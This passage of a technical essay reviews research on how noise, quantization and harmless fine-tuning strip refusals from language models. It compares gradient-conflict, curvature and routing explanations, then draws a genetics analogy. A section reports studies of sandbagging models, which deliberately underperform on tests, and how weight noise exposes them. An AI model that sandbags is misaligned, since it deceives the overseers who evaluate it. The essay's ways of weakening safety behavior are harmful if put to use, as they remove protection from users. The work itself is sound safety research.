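With equal numbers of random tries, weight noise and output biases gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues credit the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. The model soup's small gain fits this explanation, since a single set of weights can't benefit from voting. The researchers conclude that useful structure near the pretrained weights isn't needed to explain these results, but they don't rule out that it exists.

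Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose a second explanation, that the perturbations activate abilities the model already has. They trained a single vector per layer and added it to the model's activations for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, accuracy averaged 74.6 percent with this constant shift, 74.5 percent with LoRA and 62.0 percent for the unaltered models. If a constant shift can bring out an existing ability, a random weight change may sometimes produce part of that shift.

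A chat model that refuses also has the ability to give harmful answers, so random search might find copies that comply. The safety basin gives some reason to doubt that finding them is easy, since refusals held up in the random directions Peng and colleagues tried. But they tried at most a handful of directions per model, whereas the thicket experiments tried thousands. A compliant copy that turns up once in 1,000 draws would not have appeared on their maps.

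The thicket results are consistent with the ES paradox. Weight changes in many directions can improve a model that has had little training on a task. After hundreds of training steps on that task, the model is near a peak in performance, and random changes of the same size make it worse.

### Noise that disrupts a trained behavior

Noise disrupts some trained behaviors before it damages the underlying abilities. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to the weights of models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Ordinary models got worse as the noise increased, but sandbagging models often got better. Mistral Large, with about 120 billion weights, recovered its full performance in a setting where it had underperformed without being told to.

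Adding noise improved performance both in models that Tice and colleagues had prompted to underperform and in models they had fine-tuned to do so. They attribute this to noise disrupting the mechanism for underperforming while leaving much of the underlying ability intact. But in a small replication with Qwen 2.5 1.5B on grade-school math, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reports an improvement for only some of the random draws of noise.

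In both refusal and sandbagging, the model could produce the answer, but a learned behavior stops it. Isotropic noise targets neither the behavior nor the ability, so if it removes the behavior first, the behavior must be more sensitive to noise. The same order appears at the edge of the safety basin, where the model no longer refuses but still writes fluently.

### Rounding the weights

The most common source of noise-like changes in practice is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. To compare its error with the basin maps, suppose the weights in a block follow a bell curve and the grid covers three standard deviations on each side. The typical rounding error is the grid spacing divided by √12. With 8 bits per weight, the error vector is about 0.7 percent as long as the weight vector. With 4 bits it is about 12 percent as long, and with 3 bits about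 25 percent.

The 8-bit error is tiny compared with the random changes of about 50 percent that broke every model. The 4-bit and 3-bit errors are large enough that the width of a particular model's basin could matter. They are also larger than the 1 percent change that ended safe behavior along Llama 2's harmful direction, so whether safe behavior survives them depends on how much of the error lies in that direction.

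Uncorrelated rounding errors of equal variance have no preferred direction, so they can leave an update mostly intact even when they are much larger than its change to each weight. The GRPO update to Qwen3-4B had a length of 1.00 and changed a typical weight by only 0.000016. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, 4-bit rounding moves each one by about 0.0023, nearly 150 times as much. But the individual errors mostly cancel along the direction of the update, so their combined size in that direction is also only about 0.0023, or 0.2 percent of the update's length.

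This cancellation fails if the starting weights already lie on the grid. Suppose someone rounds a model, fine-tunes it with very small changes, and rounds it again to the same grid. Every weight that moved less than half a grid step returns to its old value. If all the weights moved less than that, the rounding error would be the exact reverse of the fine-tuning update rather than a random change. A small safety update to an already rounded model could disappear this way.

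Practical methods differ from isotropic noise in two more ways. First, they usually give each block of weights its own grid, with wider spacing for blocks with larger weights, so the errors in those blocks are larger too. Second, some methods choose the rounding to change the model's internal outputs on sample texts as little as possible, which reduces the error in directions that matter for those texts. If the samples contain no harmful requests, this does not protect directions that matter only for refusal. The k/n estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for plain rounding, but refusal has to be tested separately for each method and number of bits.

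### Noise in the activations

Noise can also enter a model's activations without changing any weights. High dimension gives much less protection against this noise because a layer has far fewer activations per token than the model has weights. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a random vector typically has 1/64 of its length along any one direction, compared with about 1/84,000 in weight space. This matters if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, as the work of Arditi and colleagues suggests.

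*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the activations of open-weight models raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27 percent. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that developers can also weaken an aligned model's safety unintentionally when they approximate its activations to make it cheaper to run.

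## Why harmless fine-tuning is not a random change

Plain rounding and added noise produce weight changes that are close to isotropic, as premise 2 assumes. Fine-tuning favors particular directions, even when its data and purpose are harmless, because every step follows a gradient computed from examples of how to answer people. Whether the resulting change misses the safety subspace depends on the data and the model, so we can't determine this from the k/n calculation.

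### How quickly refusals can disappear

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of two chat models for about 25 steps on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose from 6 to 75 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 64 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples before fine-tuning lowered both starting rates to zero, but the same 100 harmless examples then raised them to 60 and 68 percent.

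This lowered the Llama model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost almost a third of its margin above chance. The Qwen model lost less than a tenth, so it is better evidence that a model can stop refusing and still keep most of its other abilities.

Smaller effects are common. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), Guan, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 random Alpaca examples and found no increase in harmfulness, which scored 1.18 on the five-point scale before training and 1.13 after. Training on all of Alpaca raised the score only to 1.38. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues trained on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a dataset similar to Alpaca, with less than half the step size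 Guo and colleagues used. Attack success rose from 2 to 13 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 3 to 10 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the spread comes from training details unrelated to the content of the data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports that using fewer examples per training step tended to raise the attack success rate. A single figure for the damage from benign fine-tuning would therefore mean little.

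The direction of the weight change is more consistent than its effect. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked three models throughout benign LoRA training on Alpaca and Dolly. They had already fine-tuned each model on harmful answers and taken the resulting weight change as a "danger direction". They built a "safety direction" by training on pairs of better and worse answers. On both datasets, all three models moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

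In Qwen3 8B, the weight change's component along the danger direction reached 6.0 early in training. A random change to 8 billion weights would typically need a length of about 540,000 to move the model that far along a given direction. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, that is 300 times the length of the model's weight vector.

Some of this overlap may come from the training method rather than from harmful content. The harmful and benign training both taught the model to reproduce written answers, which could change any chat model in similar ways, while the safety direction came from a different method. A safety direction built by training on written safe answers would have been a better control. Under either explanation, the change from benign training is not isotropic.

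### How curvature can bend a harmless path

Could training reach the safety subspace even if its first step misses it? Springer and colleagues argue that it can, under three conditions that they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Low-rank sensitivity. The Fisher matrix F has curvature of at least λ along k directions, and the curvatures along all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
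2. Initial orthogonality. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, g, has a component of length at most ε in the safety subspace.
3. Curvature coupling. As the weights move, the gradient turns toward the safety subspace at a rate of at least γ.

The third condition involves H, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The condition is |F^(1/2) P H g| ≥ γ, where P is the projection onto the safety subspace and F^(1/2) gives more weight to movement along sharper directions.

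Gradient descent with very small steps follows the path dθ/dt = −g(θ), where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration. The gradient changes at the rate H dθ/dt, so d²θ/dt² = −H dθ/dt, which equals Hg at the start. The path to second order is therefore

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + an error of order t³.

Projecting both sides onto the safety subspace nearly removes the first term, because g is nearly orthogonal to that subspace. This leaves (t²/2)PHg, so movement within the subspace grows as t². Under the quadratic formula, damage grows with the square of that movement and comes to at least about γ²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage.

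A model with only two weights, x and y, is enough to see the effect. Let the safety damage be ½y², so that x has no influence on safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − 0.2xy.

Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where the gradient is (−1, 0). The first step raises x and does not change y. But once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss. The equations of motion are dx/dt = 1 + 0.2y and dy/dt = 0.2x. At first x is about t, so y is about 0.1t² and the damage is about 0.005t⁴. The table gives exact solutions.

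| Training time t | x | y | Safety damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.100 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.405 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 1.69 | 1.42 |

Without the term 0.2xy, y would stay at zero. Reversing the term's sign would push y down instead of up and do the same damage.

The early part of the curve changes if the first gradient overlaps the safety subspace even slightly. Suppose the loss also contains −0.05y. Then y is about 0.05t + 0.1t², and the direct push (the first term) outweighs the effect of curvature (the second) until t = 0.5. Damage at first grows as t², as it ordinarily does with such an overlap.

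### What "inevitable" means here

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as structurally inevitable on any path that meets these conditions. The claim covers only some short, unspecified time. The theorem assumes that the starting model is already optimal for the safety skill, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about how damage grows nearby. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss and infinitely small steps, whereas real training takes finite steps on changing batches of examples, usually with an optimizer that rescales the gradient.

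The team did not measure γ, so how many models and datasets meet the third condition is an open question. The condition needs only the product Hg, which standard methods can calculate with about as much compute as a few gradients. The team calls the necessary second-derivative calculation computationally prohibitive, but that is true only of the full matrix H.

The condition also leaves much of the original question unanswered. If Hg pointed in a random direction, only about k/n of its squared length would fall in the safety subspace, and the drift would be negligible. Something must therefore turn Hg toward that subspace. One possible cause is that useful and harmful training share directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. If the fine-tuning loss curves sharply along the same directions as the safety loss, H will amplify whatever part of g lies there. But then g itself may well overlap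 the safety subspace from the first step, and curvature would be less necessary to explain the damage.

The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. The damage formula has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times, so the published steps don't establish the bound. If the safety loss has no curvature along the first step and the starting model is optimal, the t³ term must vanish, because damage can't be negative. Errors of order t⁴ would remain, and they could add to the predicted damage or offset it. The safety subspace can also rotate during training. The correction for this is of order t², the same as the drift, so the bound holds only if the coupling is strong enough.

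Wang and colleagues recorded movement along the danger direction that was fastest at the start and slowed later, whereas under the theory, curvature-driven drift should start slowly and accelerate. This is evidence against the t² law but does not refute it, because the danger direction is not the Fisher subspace and a shrinking step size could explain the slowdown.

Safety collapsed late in training, as a t⁴ law would predict, but for a different reason. In Qwen3 8B, the safety score (from a separate scoring model) fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early drift, then to below 1 as the drift slowed. Longer runs on Alpaca show a similar pattern. With 3,000 examples, the model moved about 8 along the danger direction and its score fell by about 1.2, while with 50,000 examples it moved about 12 and the score fell by about 5.3. Moving 1.5 times as far lowered the score more than four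 times as much, whereas a quadratic formula would give 2.25 times. This resembles a model crossing the edge of its safety basin.

### The overlap experiment

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler part of their theory, that fine-tuning updates do more harm when they overlap the sharp safety directions. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once with all weights free to change. The table gives average harmfulness on the five-point scale for the AdvBench instructions.

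| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 grade-school math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
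| Reckless financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on one hundred harmless math problems brought the Qwen model's harmfulness most of the way to the level it reached after openly harmful training. The Llama model was much less affected, and with LoRA, two of the three ordinary datasets left it no more harmful than before. The paper's remark that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is therefore slightly too strong.

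The team's overlap score is

(RΔθ)ᵀ F (RΔθ),

where Δθ is the finished weight change and R is the random projection that the team also used to estimate F. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the quadratic damage formula. When all the weights could change, financial advice, medical advice and openly harmful answers scored clearly higher than the three ordinary datasets.

The exception was the set of Alpaca examples that He, Xia and Henderson had selected with a gradient-matching method because they damage safety. These examples raised harmfulness about as much as the bad advice did, but their overlap score didn't clearly stand out from those of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or Alpaca's variety could explain this. This failure matters because the set was the only dataset in the table with harmless content that did severe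 damage in both fully trained models. The datasets that the score did pick out contain bad advice or more harmful material.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The team suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that make the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or that a first-order score misses the effects of curvature. The second suggestion is hard to accept, because Δθ is the total change at the end of training and already includes any drift that curvature caused.

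The score also grows with the squared length of the update, so a dataset can score highly by moving the weights farther, even if the direction of the update is no closer to the safety subspace. Dividing each score by the average score for random changes of the same length would test premise 2 directly. Each model was scored only once, at the end of training, so the experiment cannot show whether damage grows as t⁴.

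### Examples that pull against safety

A rival explanation needs no curvature. Suppose a model takes one gradient step of size η on a training example a. To first order, its loss on some other text b falls by

η (g_a · g_b),

where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss on the two texts. If a harmless example and a harmful answer have gradients that point partly the same way, learning the first makes the second more likely. The damage begins with the first step, and examples with the greatest overlap do most of it.

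The best-known evidence comes from He, Xia and Henderson. They found that training on 100 benign examples chosen for their gradients raised the attack success rate above 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random examples (recounted in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and math questions. Guan and colleagues instead chose statistical outliers, without comparing them to any harmful text, and training on these roughly tripled Llama 2's harmfulness score.

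Bach and colleagues sorted the examples in the Dolly dataset by gradient length. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate was 18 percent after training on the fifth of the data with the longest gradients, 13 percent after training on a random fifth, and 6 percent after training on a fifth near the median. The long gradients came mostly from tasks with terse answers, which differ from a chat model's wordy style. Training on these examples also brought the model's output probabilities closer to those it had before alignment.

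If a minority of examples weakens a model's safety behavior, removing them should help. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples in a public post-training dataset with those of unsafe responses, and removed the 20 percent that were most similar. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreaking attack by up to 22 percent, though the protection was far from complete. The improvement held across three model families, with little or no loss of general ability.

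Wang and colleagues gave several such scores a harder test. They ranked each dataset by predicted risk, drew five groups of 1,000 examples from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each group. Their own score compares an example's update with the danger and safety directions. With this score, attack success for Qwen3 8B on Dolly fell from 71 percent in the riskiest group to 3 percent in the safest. The outlier score from Guan and colleagues did not produce a steady decline in any of six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3 8B on Alpaca, its ranking was nearly reversed, with attack success of 3 percent in the supposedly riskiest group and 26 percent in the safest. The choice of examples evidently has a large effect on safety, but gradient length alone predicts that effect poorly.

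Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can break safety even when the examples conflict little with it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety according to the method of He, Xia and Henderson. Attacks still succeeded 53 to 55 percent of the time, depending on how much extra safety training the model had received, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. When they selected examples with the method of Guan and colleagues, the rate was 62 to 71 percent, and in one case higher than for random examples. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

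That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The lowest-ranked examples overlap less than the rest, but they may still overlap somewhat. Guo and colleagues also changed all the weights with fairly large steps, while Wang and colleagues used LoRA. Large steps could outweigh differences between examples that determine the outcome in gentler training.

### A broken route from recognition to refusal

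Guo and colleagues propose that after benign fine-tuning, a model still recognizes harmful requests, but this recognition no longer triggers refusal. *DataShield* (2026) starts from the similar hypothesis that such training mainly makes a model more compliant overall, and it measures compliance separately from the model's perception of harm.

The simplest evidence that the damaged model still recognizes harmful requests comes from forcing it to begin its response with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without any change to the weights, this cut one Llama model's attack success rate from 86 to 35 percent, and a more heavily safety-trained version's from 60 to 2 percent. Training on ten refusals brought the rate to zero, much as Zhang and colleagues had restored refusals with a single example. But beginning with an apology makes a refusal more likely whatever the request. If the phrase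 made the model refuse harmless requests just as often, the lower attack success rates would be weak evidence that it recognizes harmful ones.

The team also translated each layer's activations into scores for possible next words. In the damaged model, the scores for refusal words still rose toward the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher.

Guo and colleagues estimated safety curvature from the gradients of 100 refusals and found that harmless fine-tuning changed it most clearly near the output. Safety training had lowered the largest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the final layer, while many middle layers became even flatter. In a model trained on science questions, the corresponding rise in science curvature was only 1.2-fold.

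This sharpening may be a result of lost refusals. In the earlier two-response model, the gradient of the safety loss is pG/(1 − p), where p is the probability of complying. When p rises for any reason, the gradient gets larger, and so does the curvature estimated from it. That would not explain why the middle layers flattened, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

In a further experiment, the team copied activations from the aligned model into the damaged one at the position where the response begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97 percent of the original margin of refusal words over compliant ones. That copy would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had occurred, because the model does almost nothing after the final layer except convert activations into word scores. Copies at earlier layers are a better test of where the damage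 lies, and they had less effect. This suggests that later computation contributes to the failure, although the later layers could also have drawn on uncorrected activations from the prompt.

LoRA weakened the standard Llama model's safety behavior more slowly than ordinary fine-tuning did. After 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 2 percent with LoRA and 75 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 45 and 71 percent.

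### Guard models

Developers also use guard models, which screen requests for another model and do little besides judge safety. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TamperBench, used LoRA to fine-tune three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They propose that specialization makes guard models brittle because it concentrates safety in a few directions that any further training is likely to disturb.

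Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, went from refusing 85 percent of harmful prompts to refusing none. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35 to 5 percent. LlamaGuard's rose from 5 to 15 percent, but it also complied slightly more often.

These percentages are based on 20 prompts and a list of keywords, which suits guard models badly because they label requests, and a label needn't contain a refusal. By this measure, the unmodified LlamaGuard "refused" only one prompt in 20, and 90 percent of its outputs counted as ambiguous. After training, all of Granite Guardian's outputs were ambiguous, and the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. The model had probably broken down, so its collapse is poor evidence about safety directions specifically. In a sounder test of WildGuard, with a separate model as judge and four sets of harmful prompts,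 attack success rose from 9 to 17 percent.

Hossain and colleagues found that training changed activations in a far from random way. In WildGuard, the part of the change within a 32-dimensional safety subspace was about 65 percent as long as the whole change, compared with about 9 percent for a random change in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But the subspace also includes directions in which activations vary most from prompt to prompt, and training on almost anything might change activations along those directions.

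### What would tell the explanations apart

The three accounts are more compatible than the arguments for them suggest, and could all be true of the same model. The broken-route account concerns where in the network the damage lies, while the gradient-conflict and curvature accounts concern why training leads there.

The curvature and conflict explanations predict different timing. To test them, someone could fix a safety subspace in advance, fine-tune with a small constant step size, and record the movement inside the subspace at every step. If conflict dominates, the movement should grow in proportion to t from the beginning. If curvature dominates, it should start near zero and grow as t². Computing Hg before training would provide a second check, because the curvature explanation also predicts the direction of the drift.

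Testing whether particular examples matter requires comparing updates of equal length. If the least conflicting examples still end refusals when their update is at most as long as a safe dataset's, conflict can't be the main cause. Testing the specialization hypothesis similarly requires comparing guard models with general chat models of the same size after the same training.

The cleanest test of the routing account would be to put the aligned model's late layers back into the damaged model and leave everything else unchanged. If the account is right, refusals should return, and swapping the same number of early or middle layers should restore far fewer of them. A probe that detects harmfulness from the middle layers should also work as well after benign fine-tuning as before.

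Any of these experiments could include, as a control, a random change with the same length as the real update in each weight matrix. This control would test premise 2 most directly, because if benign fine-tuning were effectively random, the random change and the real update would do similar damage.

### Which accidents are still random

Treating a weight change as random is still reasonable when the change doesn't depend on what the weights do. The main practical case is plain rounding, along with independent noise from faulty storage or analog hardware. Most of the distance that evolution strategies move a model is also random in this sense, though the small part that improves the score is not. The random model doesn't fit rounding methods calibrated on sample texts, because their errors depend on those texts. It also doesn't fit any fine-tuning on data, including LoRA, whose low-rank updates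 can do less harm than ordinary ones but are no more isotropic.

The size of these accidental weight changes is a poor guide to how much they damage safety. If Guo and colleagues used Adam, their 25 steps moved no weight by more than about 0.00125, roughly half the typical error from the 4-bit rounding described earlier. A developer who checked only how far the weights had moved would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning was safer than the rounding.

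## Mutational target size and its counterpart in model weights

Like random weight changes, DNA mutations arise without regard to their effects. The chance that a mutation changes a particular trait depends on the trait's mutational target size, which plays roughly the same role in a genome as the dimension k of the safety subspace does in a model. Comparing the two helps clarify which accidental weight changes the k/n calculation describes well, and the genetic estimates show how hard such a quantity is to measure.

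### From target size to mutation rate

A genome is a long string written in four chemical letters, and each position in it is called a site. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons et al., 2018) defines a trait's mutational target size, L, as the number of sites at which a mutation would affect the trait. If each site mutates with probability μ per generation, each copy of the genome that a parent passes on carries an average of Lμ new mutations that affect the trait.

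Lohmueller (2014), in *The Impact of Population Demography and Selection on the Genetic Architecture*, simulated human traits with a target of 70,000 sites and a mutation rate of one per 100 million sites per generation. The product is 0.0007, so about one egg or sperm in 1,400 carries a new mutation that affects the trait. Over 1,000 generations, a single line of descent has about an even chance of acquiring at least one. The target includes only sites where a mutation would alter a protein. A typical human gene has about 934 such sites, so the target is equivalent to about 75 genes.

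The human genome has about 3 billion sites, so this target makes up 0.0023 percent of it. If all sites mutate equally often, each new mutation has a 0.0023 percent chance of hitting the target. Each genome copy acquires about 30 new mutations per generation at Lohmueller's rate, so the expected number that hit the target is 30 times 0.0023 percent, which is again 0.0007.

Adding DNA that doesn't affect the trait would lower the share but leave the rate at 0.0007. Adding weights to a model has the same effect when the noise per weight is fixed.

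*Comprehensive Mutational Landscape of Yeast Mutator Strains* notes that the six types of single-letter change occur at uneven rates. The trait-changing rate is therefore the sum of the rates at each site in the target, and a target with many fast-mutating sites mutates more often than its size alone would predict. Similarly, under relative noise, which is proportional to each weight's size, a safety subspace that mainly involves large weights receives more noise than its dimension alone would predict.

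### How far the estimates differ

Researchers can estimate target size by causing mutations and counting how many change the trait. Gruber, Vogel and colleagues (2012), in *Contrasting Properties of Gene-Specific Regulatory, Coding, and Copy Number Mutations*, used this method to study one yeast gene's activity. They linked the gene's control region to a fluorescent protein, treated the cells with a mutation-causing chemical, and measured how brightly each cell glowed. They estimated that about 3 percent of the treated cells had a mutation that changed their brightness. The chemical had raised the rate of another, well-studied kind of mutation 5,737-fold, so they divided their estimate by that number to get a natural rate of 5.3 trait-changing mutations per million genome copies per generation.

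Dividing this rate by the rate of all mutations gives the target's share of the genome. In another yeast experiment, each genome copy gained about four single-letter mutations in 2,000 generations, or 0.002 per generation. The target for this one gene's activity would then be roughly 0.3 percent of the genome. The figure is rough because the two experiments used different strains and the brightness measurements could miss small effects.

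Most of the target lay outside the gene being measured. Gruber and colleagues found no change in the fluorescent gene or its control region in 81 percent of the mutants they isolated. *Mutational sources of trans-regulatory variation affecting gene expression in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a later study of the same gene's activity, describes 69 mutations outside the gene and its control region, scattered widely across the genome. A small target can therefore be spread across the genome, just as a low-dimensional safety subspace can involve weights in every layer.

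Estimates of the mutational target for yeast growth run from about 1 percent of mutations to more than 90 percent. The high estimate comes from *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues, 2024). The team used yeast lines that researchers had propagated for about 2,000 generations, starting each new colony from a single cell of the previous one. Even a slow-growing mutant could found the next colony, so harmful mutations accumulated. The team measured the growth of 70 such lines under a microscope. After about four single-letter mutations each, 56 percent grew significantly more slowly than their ancestor and 4 percent grew faster.

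The team then fitted a distribution of mutation effects to these measurements. Its best estimate was that 94 percent of single-letter mutations affect growth, but the 95 percent interval ran from 6 to 100 percent. The team contrasts this with Lynch and colleagues' finding that only 0.1 to 1.8 percent of yeast mutations have "discernible" effects on fitness.

Much of the disagreement is about how large an effect must be to count. Most of the estimated effects are tiny, and tiny effects are hard to distinguish from no effect in any experiment. The target size calculated from the best-fitting distribution depends heavily on the cutoff.

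| Which mutations count | Share of single-letter mutations |
|---|---|
| Any effect on growth | 94% |
| Effect larger than one part in a million | 42% |
| Slows growth by more than 1 percent | 7.5% |

The value of k for a safety subspace likewise depends on the curvature cutoff, because many directions have only slight curvature. Reporting k without the cutoff would be as uninformative as reporting that yeast growth has a mutational target of 7.5 percent without mentioning the 1 percent slowdown used as the cutoff there.

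Researchers can't expose people to mutagens, so they infer human target sizes from genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with higher or lower values of a trait. Simons and colleagues fitted a model of mutation, selection and chance to the 697 variants then linked to height and the 97 linked to body mass index. They estimated targets of about 5 million sites for height and 1 million for body mass index. These estimates include only mutations in the range of selection strengths that the studies could detect. Such mutations account for about 50 percent of the genetic variation in height and 15 percent in body mass index.

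*Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (Zhu, Simons and colleagues, 2026) is a larger analysis, with a related model, of 164 human traits and diseases. The median target was 1.32 percent of the genome, or about 40 million sites, for brain-related traits and 0.27 percent for the others. The method depends on the strength of the associations as well as their number. If the same total genetic effect is divided among more sites, each site contributes less, so the variants a study detects tend to pass its threshold only narrowly.

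The inferred size of a mutational target also depends on assumptions about selection. In *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation*, Bertram and Shafiei (2026) note that standard models can explain how much traits vary only if at least 1 percent of the fruit fly's main gene-bearing DNA affects each trait. Those models assume that the best value of a trait never changes. When Bertram and Shafiei let it drift slowly, a target of 100,000 sites produced about as much inherited variation as a million sites do in the standard model.

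### One changed weight and noise on every weight

The counterpart of a trait's target share is k/n, the safety subspace's share of the dimensions. The definition of target size and Fisher's model of adaptation, described later, come from genetics. The single-weight proof, the threshold calculation and the extension of Fisher's model to flat weight directions were derived for this comparison. They follow from the definitions, and none of the experiments described so far tests them directly.

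The model's version of a point mutation is a change to one randomly chosen weight. To find its average projected share, take k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the safety subspace. Each direction is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. If only weight i changes, the projected share is

pᵢ = the sum of the squares of the i-th numbers in the k lists.

The sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ includes every number in every list once, so it equals k, and the average over all n weights is k/n.

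Isotropic noise has the same average share. The average is k/n for any random change of fixed length if every weight has the same average squared change and the product of the changes to any two different weights averages zero. Single-weight changes meet the second condition because at least one of the two changes is always zero.

A change to a single weight has to be enormous to match the total length of the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 on each of 7 billion weights has a length of about 167, while a typical weight might be 0.02. A memory fault that flips one bit can change a stored number by that much, but few other accidents would.

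Single-weight changes and isotropic noise have the same average share of their squared length inside the safety subspace, but the distributions around that average can be very different. Suppose the subspace consists of 100 of a model's 7 billion weights. A change to one randomly chosen weight has a 1 in 70 million chance of falling entirely inside the subspace, and otherwise misses it. Each draw of isotropic noise has about one part in 70 million of its squared length inside, give or take 14 percent.

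The contrast disappears if the subspace is spread evenly over all the weights. Every pᵢ then equals k/n, so changing any one weight hits the subspace slightly, just as noise does. Rare full hits therefore require both a sparse change and a subspace that lines up with individual weights. A genetic target lines up with sites by definition, since each site either affects the trait or doesn't. In the experiments on refusal, the closest counterpart to a genetic target is the set of weights that Wei and colleagues zeroed, which made up less than 3 percent of the model.

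Changing many weights at once falls between the two cases. If 70 million randomly chosen weights change by equal amounts, they include one of the 100 safety weights on average and have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. However, each safety weight that changes accounts for only one part in 70 million of the change's squared length.

### When damage has a threshold

Single-weight changes and noise of the same total length do the same damage on average if damage grows with the square of the change's length inside the subspace and all 100 safety directions are equally sensitive. Their average damage would differ if damage began only at a threshold, and the abrupt edge of the safety basin suggests something close to that.

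Let τ be the distance the weights must move within the subspace before refusals fail, and suppose again that the subspace consists of 100 individual weights. The table gives the chance that one random change ends refusals.

| Total length of the change | One random weight | Isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000τ | 1 in 70 million | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| 8,400τ | 1 in 70 million | about 50% |
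| 10,000τ | 1 in 70 million | 99% |

A single-weight change longer than τ ends refusals only if it hits one of the 100 safety weights, and a longer change is no more likely to hit one. Noise almost never ends refusals until its total length approaches τ√(n/k), or about 8,400τ, and almost always ends them soon after. So k/n is the probability of losing refusals only for the single-weight change. For noise, it determines the length at which refusals end, and reading it as a probability would badly underestimate the danger of large noise and overestimate that of small noise.

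Repeated single-weight changes and repeated noise also differ in how predictably they end refusals. Suppose that each change has length τ, so that a full hit is just enough to end refusals. Single-weight changes take 70 million tries on average to produce a hit, but the first could come at any time, with a 10 percent chance that it comes within the first 7 million. Noise also takes about 70 million steps to drift a distance τ inside the subspace, but that number varies by only about 14 percent, and refusals are practically certain to continue through the first 7 million steps. A developer could therefore monitor the accumulated noise and stop in time, but would get no such warning before a single-weight hit.

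### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher modeled mutations as random steps in a high-dimensional space. In his model, an organism is a point whose coordinates are its traits, such as body size or beak length. Fitness is highest at one point, the optimum, and falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction and is beneficial if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

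Let z be the organism's distance from the optimum and D the number of traits. By the law of cosines, a step that makes an angle φ with the direction of the optimum changes the squared distance from z² to

z² − 2rz cos φ + r².

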